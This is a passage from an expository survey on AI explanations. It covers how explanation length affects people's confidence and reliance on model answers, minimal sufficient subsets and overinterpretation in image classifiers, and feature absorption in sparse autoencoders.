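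Longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer without helping them to spot errors. The evidence for the effect on confidence was strong. The data were 25 times as probable if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they did not, and the ratio was more than 100 when short explanations were compared with no reasons. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data moderately favoured no real difference between the two.

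Readers in this experiment were bound to be poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because the researchers attached "sure" or "not sure" to answers regardless of how confident the model was. The other 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations and did only slightly better, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information that the models had. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, discrimination improved for all three models, so a few words about confidence helped readers more than a hundred words of reasons.

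The long explanations also contained more reasons than the short ones, so we can't tell from this experiment whether readers were responding to the length or the content.

### Reliance on right and wrong answers

A reader who feels more confident may still not act on that confidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether people adopted a model's answer as their own. They asked 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional model named Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some answers were a single sentence, while others added a paragraph of supporting detail. The researchers generated these paragraphs by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

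The paragraph raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when Theta was right and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when Theta was wrong. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the justification at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. The paragraph also reduced the share of readers who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%.

This kind of persuasion can still make people more accurate overall, if the model is usually right. Let p be the share of questions the model gets right, and suppose people rely on it at the same rates as in this experiment. The paragraph then changes their accuracy by

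11.0 × p − 4.6 × (1 − p) percentage points

which is positive whenever p is above about 30%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise from about 63% to 72%. The cost falls on the remaining 10% of questions, where readers would be less likely than before to catch the error.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared kinds of explanation on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few participants could solve themselves. The model DeepSeek R1 supplied the answers, half of which were wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different version: the answer alone, the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers in this experiment, which used exam problems,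 and in the one with Theta, which used factual questions.

| Task | What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| | Answer and paragraph | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| | Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| | Answer, paragraph and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| Exam problems | Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
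| | Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| | Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The difference is negative for some of the factual questions because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. The paragraph raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones, but the researchers did not report the gap between these increases as significant. Three links to relevant web pages worked better, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones, although people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. Adding the paragraph to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers by almost nine points.

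Sometimes the extra text exposed a mistake. Three of the twelve paragraphs written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. The one-sentence answer alone would not have shown this contradiction. People were right 30.3% of the time when they saw a contradictory paragraph and 16.7% when they saw a consistent one.

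In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This fits poorly with their description of reasoning texts as persuasive but not informative. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Their experiment also suggests that readers may prefer one text but find another more convincing. People said the summary helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 64% of cases, against 56.5% for the full reasoning text, yet they accepted more answers with the full text. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) likewise found that readers of R1's full reasoning reported more mental demand, effort and frustration than readers of summaries. People also judged answers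 less accurately when they called the full text helpful. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

Explanations can increase reliance on AI even when their length hardly varies. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted students' grades or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, all of similar length. People followed the model more when they had an explanation, whether the model was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were 37.0% accurate on their own, 49.8% after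 seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing explanations, though their confidence rose when they saw the explanations.

### When an explanation is too short to help

Researchers had long favoured the shortest rationale, meaning the shortest piece of text that was enough to produce the model's answer, because they assumed people would find it easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on film reviews in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They built a model called LimitedInk, in which one part selects a fixed share of the words in a review and the other decides from those words alone whether the review is positive or negative. They trained both parts together so that the selected words would lead to the right label, and added a penalty that favoured continuous phrases over scattered words. Their five versions kept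 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of the text.

They then took 100 reviews that the model had labelled correctly and showed people only the selected words, with dots in place of the rest. They asked them to guess whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, other people saw random stretches of the same reviews containing the same number of words.

With 10% of the text, people's accuracy in guessing the model's label was 0.61 from the selected words and 0.63 from the random ones. As the share grew, people guessed more accurately from the selected words than from the random ones, and their accuracy began to level off only at around 40% of the text. Earlier studies of the same reviews had mostly used rationales of 10 to 30%. Very short rationales can mislead by leaving out words that change a phrase's meaning, such as the "not" in "not life-affirming".

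This experiment tests whether a person can recover the label from a fragment of the input. It is close to forward simulation, except that the person never sees the full input. It does not measure how faithful such rationales are to the model. Because the model had labelled all 100 reviews correctly, the experiment also cannot show whether short rationales help people catch mistakes.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested short, medium and long outputs from a language model, including incorrect ones. When the output was wrong, people were much more likely to answer correctly if it was medium-length than if it was short or long. When it was right, length made only a modest difference. Someone who tested only correct outputs would have concluded that length hardly mattered.

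Readers may also miss what a short explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers introduced errors into chains of reasoning, and participants seldom noticed when the error was an omission. This may be partly because people are used to filling in unstated steps in an argument. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion.

The best length also depends on whether people read the explanation or hear it. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) gave people 40 answers from a question-answering system, half of them wrong, and paid them for accepting the right ones. The evidence for each answer was either one sentence from Wikipedia or the whole passage around it, shown on a screen or read aloud by a synthetic voice. Listeners were correct 75.6% of the time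 with the sentence and 70.4% with the passage. Readers were correct 74.7% of the time with the sentence and 77.6% with the passage, but this difference was not statistically significant. Listeners can't skim or go back, so an explanation that suits a screen can be too long for a voice assistant.

Unlike the paragraphs in the Theta experiment, these explanations helped people reject wrong answers. Listeners who heard only the answer and the system's confidence in it accepted 40% of the wrong answers, while those who also heard the evidence sentence accepted 34%. One likely reason is that the evidence came from Wikipedia and did not always support the answer, whereas ChatGPT wrote the Theta paragraphs to support whatever answer it was given. The researchers also removed questions that the system answered correctly but without adequate evidence, which made the evidence more reliable than it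 would be in everyday use. Plausible passages still misled people. For example, a passage offered to support the answer that Saint Anthony of Padua is the patron saint of adoptive parents described him only as a Portuguese priest and friar.

### Words, claims and causes

Long texts usually contain more claims as well as more words. Two large experiments on political persuasion help separate the effects of claims and length, although in both the AI was arguing for a policy, not explaining its own answer.

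In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with language models. The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion on a 100-point scale. But under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product rather than the reason the models persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not significantly increase its persuasiveness.

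Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cut the AI's messages from an average of 294 words to 55 and delayed them to match human typing speed. These changes reduced the messages' effect on people's opinions by 4.2 points, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The change in speed makes it hard to say how much of the loss came from length. But when the researchers analysed claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

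*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) separated length from content more cleanly, but it measured persuasion on other language models. Replacing a model's reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length lowered the persuasion rate only from 65.8% to 62.3%, and replacing it with a single repeated conclusion raised the rate to 70.9%. These results are not evidence about people, but they suggest caution when using a language model in place of human readers, since length alone may sway it.

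Adding words to an explanation does not reliably make it more persuasive. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), differences in word count did not predict whether people chose the more sustainable option. Their choices did depend on whether the explanation described a benefit or mentioned what other people do. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that neither the length of a chatbot's answers nor how easy they were to read predicted how far it persuaded people. Neither experiment varied length independently of content, so their results are weaker evidence than those from experiments that did.

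These findings are consistent with the preference for fewer causes, because an explanation can have few causes and many words. One question Steyvers and colleagues used was about two carts that collide and stick together. The long and short explanations contained the same argument, that the carts then move at the same velocity, but the long one used more words. A reader could prefer one cause to two and still find a hundred words about that cause more convincing than twenty.

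González and colleagues also wrote single-sentence summaries that contained more information than the Wikipedia sentences but took the same time to say. Listeners described the summaries as long more often, and were correct 71.3% of the time with the summaries and 75.6% with the original sentences. Compressing an explanation to shorten it may therefore make it harder to use. To separate the effects of length, content and ease of reading, an experiment could give readers one reason or three for the same answer, in 30 words or 100, with half the answers wrong. It would need to record how easy each version was to read, how confident it made readers, and how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

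## Saliency maps and the smallest part of the input that fixes the answer

A saliency map is easier to check against the model's computation than most of the explanations in those experiments, because anyone who can run the model can remove the parts of the input it marks and see whether the answer changes. The most concise map would mark only the smallest part of the input that still produces the answer.

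### From scores to a short list

A removal-based map scores each part of the input by how far the model's confidence falls when that part is removed. A gradient-based map uses the derivative of the confidence with respect to each pixel, the rate at which the confidence would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every pixel, whereas the removal method has to run the model once for each part. Sun also describes Shapley methods, which average the effect of adding a part to different combinations of the other parts.

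These methods can rank the same parts differently. Suppose we cut a photograph of a goldfinch into four patches showing the eye, the beak, the wing and the sky. An imaginary classifier is 95% confident that the photograph shows a goldfinch if both the eye and the beak are visible. Otherwise, it is 85% confident if the wing is visible, 40% if the wing is hidden but the eye or the beak is visible, and 10% if all three are hidden.

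| Patch | Fall in confidence when only this patch is missing | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Beak | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Wing | 0 | 0.40 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 |

The wing's removal score is zero because the eye and beak keep the confidence at 95% without it. Its Shapley score is the highest because the wing raises the confidence a lot when the other patches are missing.

The simplest way to shorten a map is to keep only the k highest scores. With k = 1, the removal scores select the eye or the beak, either of which gives only 40% confidence on its own, while the Shapley scores select the wing, which gives 85%. A second way is to penalize the map for each part it marks, so that it leaves out parts that contribute too little. A third is to search for a minimal sufficient subset, a set of parts that produces the answer on its own and from which nothing can be dropped. *Generating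 Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), for example, uses such subsets to explain how a classifier labels an image.

Searching for a sufficient region usually gives a shorter explanation than keeping the highest-scoring parts of a saliency map, because a search tests the parts together. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, compared the two on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They divided each image into 49 patches and counted a region as sufficient if the classifier VGGNet kept at least 90% of its original confidence from that region alone. With ten patches, their search found a sufficient region in about 80% of images. The top ten patches from two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, were sufficient in about 50%.

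### The search, step by step

Trying every subset is feasible only for the smallest inputs. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed a search that removes one part at a time. The search needs a confidence threshold, such as 80%, and a neutral value to replace each removed part. As the neutral value, they used each part's average over the whole dataset.

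1. Mask each remaining part in turn, run the model, and permanently mask the part whose absence leaves the confidence highest. Repeat until nothing is left, and record the order.
2. Start from a fully masked input and restore the parts in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. The restored parts are the first sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original input and repeat the first two steps on what remains. Stop when the remainder no longer reaches the threshold.

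For the goldfinch, the first step removes the sky and the wing, since the confidence stays at 95% without them. It then removes the eye and the beak. The second step restores the beak, which brings the confidence to 40%, and then the eye, which brings it back to 95%, so the first subset is the eye and beak. With those masked, the wing still gives 85% and becomes the second subset. The sky alone gives 10%, so the search stops.

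The first step keeps masking parts after the confidence drops below the threshold, because the confidence can rise again as more are masked. Carter and colleagues prove that dropping any single part from one of the resulting subsets takes the confidence below the threshold, and that masking all the subsets together changes the decision. But they do not guarantee that the search finds the smallest subset. In the goldfinch example, the search finds two patches first, although the wing alone would have been enough.

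The search is also slow. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, and removing them one by one takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 runs of the model. For larger images, researchers have to use patches or remove many pixels at once.

### More than one sufficient region

The goldfinch has two sufficient subsets because the classifier has two routes to the answer. As in the four-input model, a backup route lets a subset score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. The eye and beak have a perfect sufficiency score of 0, but their comprehensiveness is just 0.10, because the wing still gives 85% without them. Citing the wing as well raises comprehensiveness to 0.85 but makes the explanation longer. If a classifier needed all three patches at once, the beak would score well on comprehensiveness but poorly on sufficiency, because removing it would change the answer but the beak alone would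 not produce it.

Real classifiers can often reach the same answer from any one of several regions of an image. Shitole and colleagues searched all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and reported an average of about two sufficient regions per image when the regions could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch. The first figure may be too high, because a breakdown in the same paper gives only one such region for 79% of images, two for 15% and more for 3%, which would make the average about 1.2. Even with the lower average, a single map would be incomplete for thousands of those images. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) therefore collects as many sufficient regions for each image as its search can find.

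Shitole and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from seeing more than one region. For each of ten images, they asked 60 students which of two versions, with different parts covered, the classifier would be more confident about. Students with a Grad-CAM or I-GOS map got 5.3 or 5.4 right on average, hardly better than guessing. Students with a diagram of up to three sufficient regions, which also showed how the confidence fell as patches were removed, got 8.6. They took longer, but they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which was not true of students with a single map. Another group saw the sufficient regions without the effects of removing patches, and scored significantly lower than those with the full diagram. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account by the same team, states that the task used images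 with several sufficient regions, so the advantage would presumably be smaller for images with only one.

A sufficient subset may also stop being sufficient when more of the image is visible. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a photograph of a ladybug in which a small set of pixels was enough for the classifier to answer "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changed the answer to "eft", a young newt, although the whole photograph gave "ladybug". The inhibitor in the four-input model can have the same effect.

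A subset of pixels is necessary if removing it changes the answer. Kelly and Chockler prove that if extra pixels could only strengthen the original answer, every necessary subset would share at least one pixel with every sufficient subset. If the two didn't overlap, masking the necessary subset would leave the sufficient one intact, so the answer wouldn't change and the masked subset wouldn't be necessary after all. But the ladybug example shows that this condition on extra pixels fails for real classifiers.

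They also measured how much larger an explanation becomes under stricter standards. Across three classifiers and three datasets, about 4% of the image on average was enough to reproduce the label. An explanation that was both sufficient and necessary, and that also reproduced the original confidence, had to include about 53%. Reproducing the label can be a very weak test. In a photograph of a washbasin, the small subset produced the right label with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image.

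### Overinterpretation

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found that a small subset of this kind can be sufficient for a model and still be meaningless to people. The study used the backward search to keep the most important 5% of the pixels in each image from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and masked the rest. A ResNet18 network classified 94.8% of the masked images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the whole images. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the masked images were right 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

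Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for an answer in a part of the image that has no meaning for people. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed only 9.1% of an image's pixels on average to be at least 90% confident. Many of those pixels lay near the image's borders. For a pizza, they traced the edge of the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light, they showed only sky.

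These subsets pass a test of faithfulness but would persuade hardly anyone, which reverses the usual worry about concise explanations. They could still be useful. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that had relied on the rulers dermatologists place beside suspicious marks. A map that favoured medically sensible regions might have hidden the ruler, and a person who rejected the concise map as nonsense would also have missed the problem.

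The search selects pixels that keep the model confident, so the model's high accuracy on the remnants is not surprising. To test whether the remnants contained real information about the objects, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on them from scratch. These reached 95.0% accuracy on remnants of new images, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on a random 5% of the pixels. However, the original network also chose which pixels to keep in the test images, and the pattern of its choices may have revealed its answer to the new networks. Randomly chosen pixels could not reveal the answer this way, yet they still supported an accuracy far above the 10% expected from guessing.

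The subsets were specific to the network that produced them. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's subsets to another ResNet18 trained on the same whole images, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. A concise map may therefore describe one trained network but be wrong about another with the same design.

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) found similar differences in a more varied set of 15 classifiers. The average sufficient subset ranged from 5% to 25% of the image, and larger models tended to need less. The subsets for the best models of each type had overlap scores between 0.14 and 0.30 with one another, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical subsets.

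The evidence conflicts on whether the size of the subset can warn of mistakes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, wrong answers had smaller subsets than right ones, but Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger subsets for wrong answers. The two studies used different images and searches, and only the CIFAR-10 experiments required a particular level of confidence.

### Evidence that people recognise

A language model can also produce a short list of evidence by copying words from the input. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language of the model's explanation affects which words it cites. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, were given texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. They had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, check a factual claim, or identify hate speech. For each text, the model gave a label, quoted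 one to three passages, and wrote a short explanation in either the text's language or English. The quoted passages stayed in the original language.

Banerjee and colleagues scored the passages by changes in the label instead of changes in probability. Comprehensiveness was the share of cases in which masking the quoted words changed the label. Sufficiency was the share in which the quoted words alone gave the same label. Higher is better for both measures. They also measured how much the passages overlapped with those people had marked. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the first task.

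| Text | Explanation | Overlap with human highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Bengali | 0.375 | 0.488 | 0.398 |
| Bengali | English | 0.507 | 0.419 | 0.451 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 0.417 | 0.719 | 0.253 |
| Hindi | English | 0.467 | 0.461 | 0.387 |

Asking for English lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of model, task and language. The drop in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19. Accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point, so the models seem to have understood the texts equally well. Overlap with human highlights rose in 16 combinations, but in only four of the eight for hate speech, where the English versions sometimes missed slang and slurs. In a smaller sample, people tended to find explanations more convincing when the overlap was higher (correlation 0.67).

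In one Hindi example, the model had to decide whether "she used an umbrella because of the rain" follows from "it was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house". Its Hindi explanation quoted both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and masking them changed its label, but its English explanation quoted only "it was raining", and masking that did not change the label.

A shorter quotation does not explain the overall pattern, because longer selections usually score better on both measures, and here one score rose while the other fell. Banerjee and colleagues see this as a sign that the English explanations justify the answer after the fact. But a model with two ways of reaching an answer would produce the same pattern if it quoted evidence for both in one language and for only one in the other. The quoted words would then be true but incomplete evidence. Either way, a person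 checking the English version would often see evidence that was more familiar but mattered less to the answer.

### Training a network to need less

So far, the concise map has been something that researchers extract from a finished model. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, instead train the network to produce a short sufficient subset along with its answer. The network gives every part of the input a score between 0 and 1, and the subset consists of the parts that score at least 0.5. The network then processes the input a second time with the other parts replaced. Training minimises

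error on the task + λ × (failure to give the same answer from the subset) + ξ × (size of the subset)

where λ and ξ set the weight of each goal. Raising ξ makes the subsets smaller but less often sufficient.

The meaning of "sufficient" depends on what replaces the rest of the input. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three versions. A subset of the input is sufficient relative to a baseline if the answer stays the same when everything else takes a fixed value, such as black. It is probabilistically sufficient if the answer usually stays the same when everything else takes random values. It is robustly sufficient if the answer stays the same for every value of the rest within a given range.

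The table compares the trained networks with two methods that explain ordinary networks: the backward search from 2018 and Anchors, which looks for rules that nearly always preserve the answer. Each cell gives the average share of the input in the subset, then how often the subset was sufficient. The image tests use the robust version and allow only small changes to the other pixels. The text tests replace the other words with a blank marker.

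| Task | Anchors | Backward search | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9.0%; 97.5% | 2.4%; 98.1% | 1.4%; 99.3% |
| ImageNet | 20.3%; 88.9% | 0.15%; 77.3% | 0.46%; 80.9% |
| Film reviews | 1.1%; 39.6% | 22.6%; 97.9% | 29.0%; 98.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10.0%; 40.2% | 12.7%; 49.3% | 39.0%; 95.9% |

For the digits, the trained network's subsets were both the smallest and the most often sufficient, and its accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points. This is good evidence that an explanation can sometimes be concise without any loss of sufficiency or accuracy. On ImageNet, the network lost 4.7 points of accuracy, and its subsets were sufficient less often than the much larger ones from Anchors. On text, the trained networks did well by selecting more words. The very short selections from Anchors were usually insufficient, which fits the earlier finding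 that people could not do much with very short rationales either.

The size of the subset also depends heavily on what replaces the other pixels. On the same digits, the trained subsets averaged 0.65% of the image when the other pixels took random values and 23.7% when they were all set to zero. A claim that 1% of an image fixes the answer therefore means little unless we know which values replaced the rest.

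Training of this kind changes the model being explained, so it does not help someone who wants to know how an existing system reached its decision. It is reasonable for someone building a new system who can accept a small loss of accuracy.

Robust sufficiency offers the strongest guarantee because it covers every input in the range, including untested ones. In the four-input model, if the other inputs can be present or absent, "because of a" is not robustly sufficient, since d can cancel a, but "because of a and b" is. For large networks, such guarantees are mostly infeasible. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete for the baseline version, so no known method can do it quickly in every case, and that the robust version is harder still. Even approximating the smallest size is hard in general. Exact methods have mainly worked on decision trees,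 linear models and small networks. The robust results in the table come from searching for changes that alter the answer, so they don't prove that no such change exists.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A photograph with 95% of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's answer may then reflect how it responds to strange images rather than how it classified the original. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises this objection to explanation methods that delete words or replace them with fixed values, and argues for altered inputs that resemble the training data. The problem affects both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It is probably worse for minimal subsets, because the search tries many strange inputs and keeps those that happen to produce the original answer.

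Blacking out patches creates sharp edges that the network may treat as features of the object. When Shitole and colleagues blurred the hidden patches instead, they found sufficient regions of a given size in more images. But blurring leaves some information behind, so the visible patches may not be sufficient on their own.

Kelly and colleagues accept that nearly all their masked images are unlike the training data. They treat subset size partly as a measure of how well a classifier handles such images, and suggest that very small subsets may be a sign of overfitting. They also note that the subsets their search tool finds usually overlap with the object that people would outline. The overinterpretation study found border pixels and patches of sky instead, so the choice of search method may partly explain why such subsets look strange.

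The retraining experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that sparse pixels carry information about the label, since a network trained only on images reduced to those pixels can learn from them. But it can't show that the original network relied on those pixels when it classified the whole photograph.

A more direct reply is to train networks on masked inputs so that they become familiar. Earlier researchers masked arbitrary words, which left open how many to mask and risked hiding the important ones. Bassan and colleagues mask only the parts that the network's own explanation leaves out. Carter and colleagues tried a simpler version on CIFAR-10, blanking a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. The sufficient subsets also became larger, so some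 of the original ones may have been small partly because the networks hadn't been trained on images with missing pixels.

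## Sparse autoencoder features: few active latents and short labels

A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered, but not what the network computed from them. To find that out, researchers look at the numbers each layer passes to the next. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 of these numbers for every token at every layer, and none has a stated meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces them with a few dozen active latents, each usually with a short label.

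### Why few active latents should be understandable ones

Let a be the list of numbers, or vector, that describes a layer's activity on one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns a into a list f of latent activations. The second half, the decoder, turns f back into an approximation â of the original:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned weights and constants, and σ sets negative values to zero, so most latents are off on any one token. The decoder holds one direction for each latent. To build â, it multiplies the direction of each active latent by that latent's activation and adds up the results. In the classic design, training minimises

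loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes active latents, so a larger λ gives a lower L0 (the average number of latents active on one token). The newer TopK and BatchTopK designs have no such penalty. They keep only the largest activations and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly.

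The case for a low L0 starts from a theory of how language models store concepts, described in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). According to the theory, a model represents each concept as a direction and fits in more concepts than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Only a few concepts apply to any one token. For "Canada", *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If the model builds its activity from a few concepts at a time, an autoencoder limited to a few latents at a time should do best by learning those same concepts.

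A small example shows why the charge is needed. Suppose a model uses two perpendicular directions, u and v, and each token contains just one of them. A dictionary (the set of decoder directions) made of u and v reconstructs every token with one active latent. But a dictionary made of u − ½v and v − ½u also reconstructs every token perfectly, since

u = 4/3 × (u − ½v) + 2/3 × (v − ½u)

and likewise for v. Both of its latents fire on every token, so neither stands for a concept. The squared error is zero for both dictionaries, and only the charge for active latents favours the right one.

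### The latent that stays silent on "short"

The two concepts in that example never occur together, but many real concepts form hierarchies, where one implies another. For example, every "short" token also starts with S. Chanin and colleagues found that, with such concepts, the preference for fewer active latents favours a dictionary that people would misread.

The model's activity on the word "short" is s + w, where s is the direction that means "starts with S" and w is whatever else the model represents about the word.

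| | Separate dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | s, w | s, s + w |
| Latents active on "sun" | s | s |
| Latents active on "short" | s and w | s + w |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Charge on "short", with directions scaled to length 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The merged dictionary is just as accurate and uses fewer latents, so it scores better in training. However, its "starts with S" latent fires on "sun" but not on "short", and nothing about the latent itself reveals the exception. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the latent for "short" has absorbed the general concept.

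They first produced absorption in a toy model with four known concepts. Concept 0 was present in 25% of the inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Then they made concept 1 occur only when concept 0 did, and changed nothing else. The latent for concept 0 stopped firing whenever concept 1 was present, a fifth of the cases where it should have fired. This would reduce the average number of active latents only from 0.40 to 0.35. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this set-up.

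They looked for the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that asked for the first letter of a word and SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. In one SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often it is right when it fires with how many cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

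Two ablations showed that latent 1085 carried the information about the letter. Chanin and colleagues measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero changed this difference far more than removing any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The component is easy to overlook because latent 1085's direction lines up with "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as latent 6510's does. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount.

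All of the hundreds of language-model SAEs tested had some absorption. Changing the number of latents or L0 sometimes reduced it but did not remove it. In SAEs with a low L0, first-letter latents tended to miss many words, though they were usually right when they fired. With a high L0, they tended to catch more words but also fire on more wrong ones. Absorption differs from feature splitting, where a large SAE has, say, one latent for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Splitting does little harm because both latents are easy to find.

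The merged dictionary's code, taken as a whole, is perfectly faithful because it reproduces the activity exactly. But it is a mistake to infer that the model is not representing the letter S because latent 6510 is inactive. People who want to use latents to detect deception or bias, for example, would be making the same kind of inference.

### Too few active latents, and too many

Researchers have mostly treated L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 for several kinds of SAE and prefer whichever has the lowest error at each L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct L0, the number of concepts that are actually active, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions.

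Their main toy model has 50 concepts, of which 11 are active on an average input, and some concepts tend to occur together. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 directions. They trained another with an L0 of 5 and compared it with a dictionary of the correct directions under the same limit. The trained dictionary, whose latents all mixed concepts, had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. A researcher relying on the usual plot would therefore choose the wrong dictionary.

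The loss is lower for the wrong dictionary because an active latent can make up for one that the sparsity limit keeps inactive. Suppose that half of the tokens containing concept a also contain b, that b is uncommon elsewhere, and that only one latent can be active. A latent with direction a has a squared error of 0 on the tokens without b and 1 on those with it, so its average error is 0.5. A latent with direction a + ½b is off by half of b on all of these tokens, so its average error is 0.25. Including half of b halves the error, but the latent no longer represents a alone.

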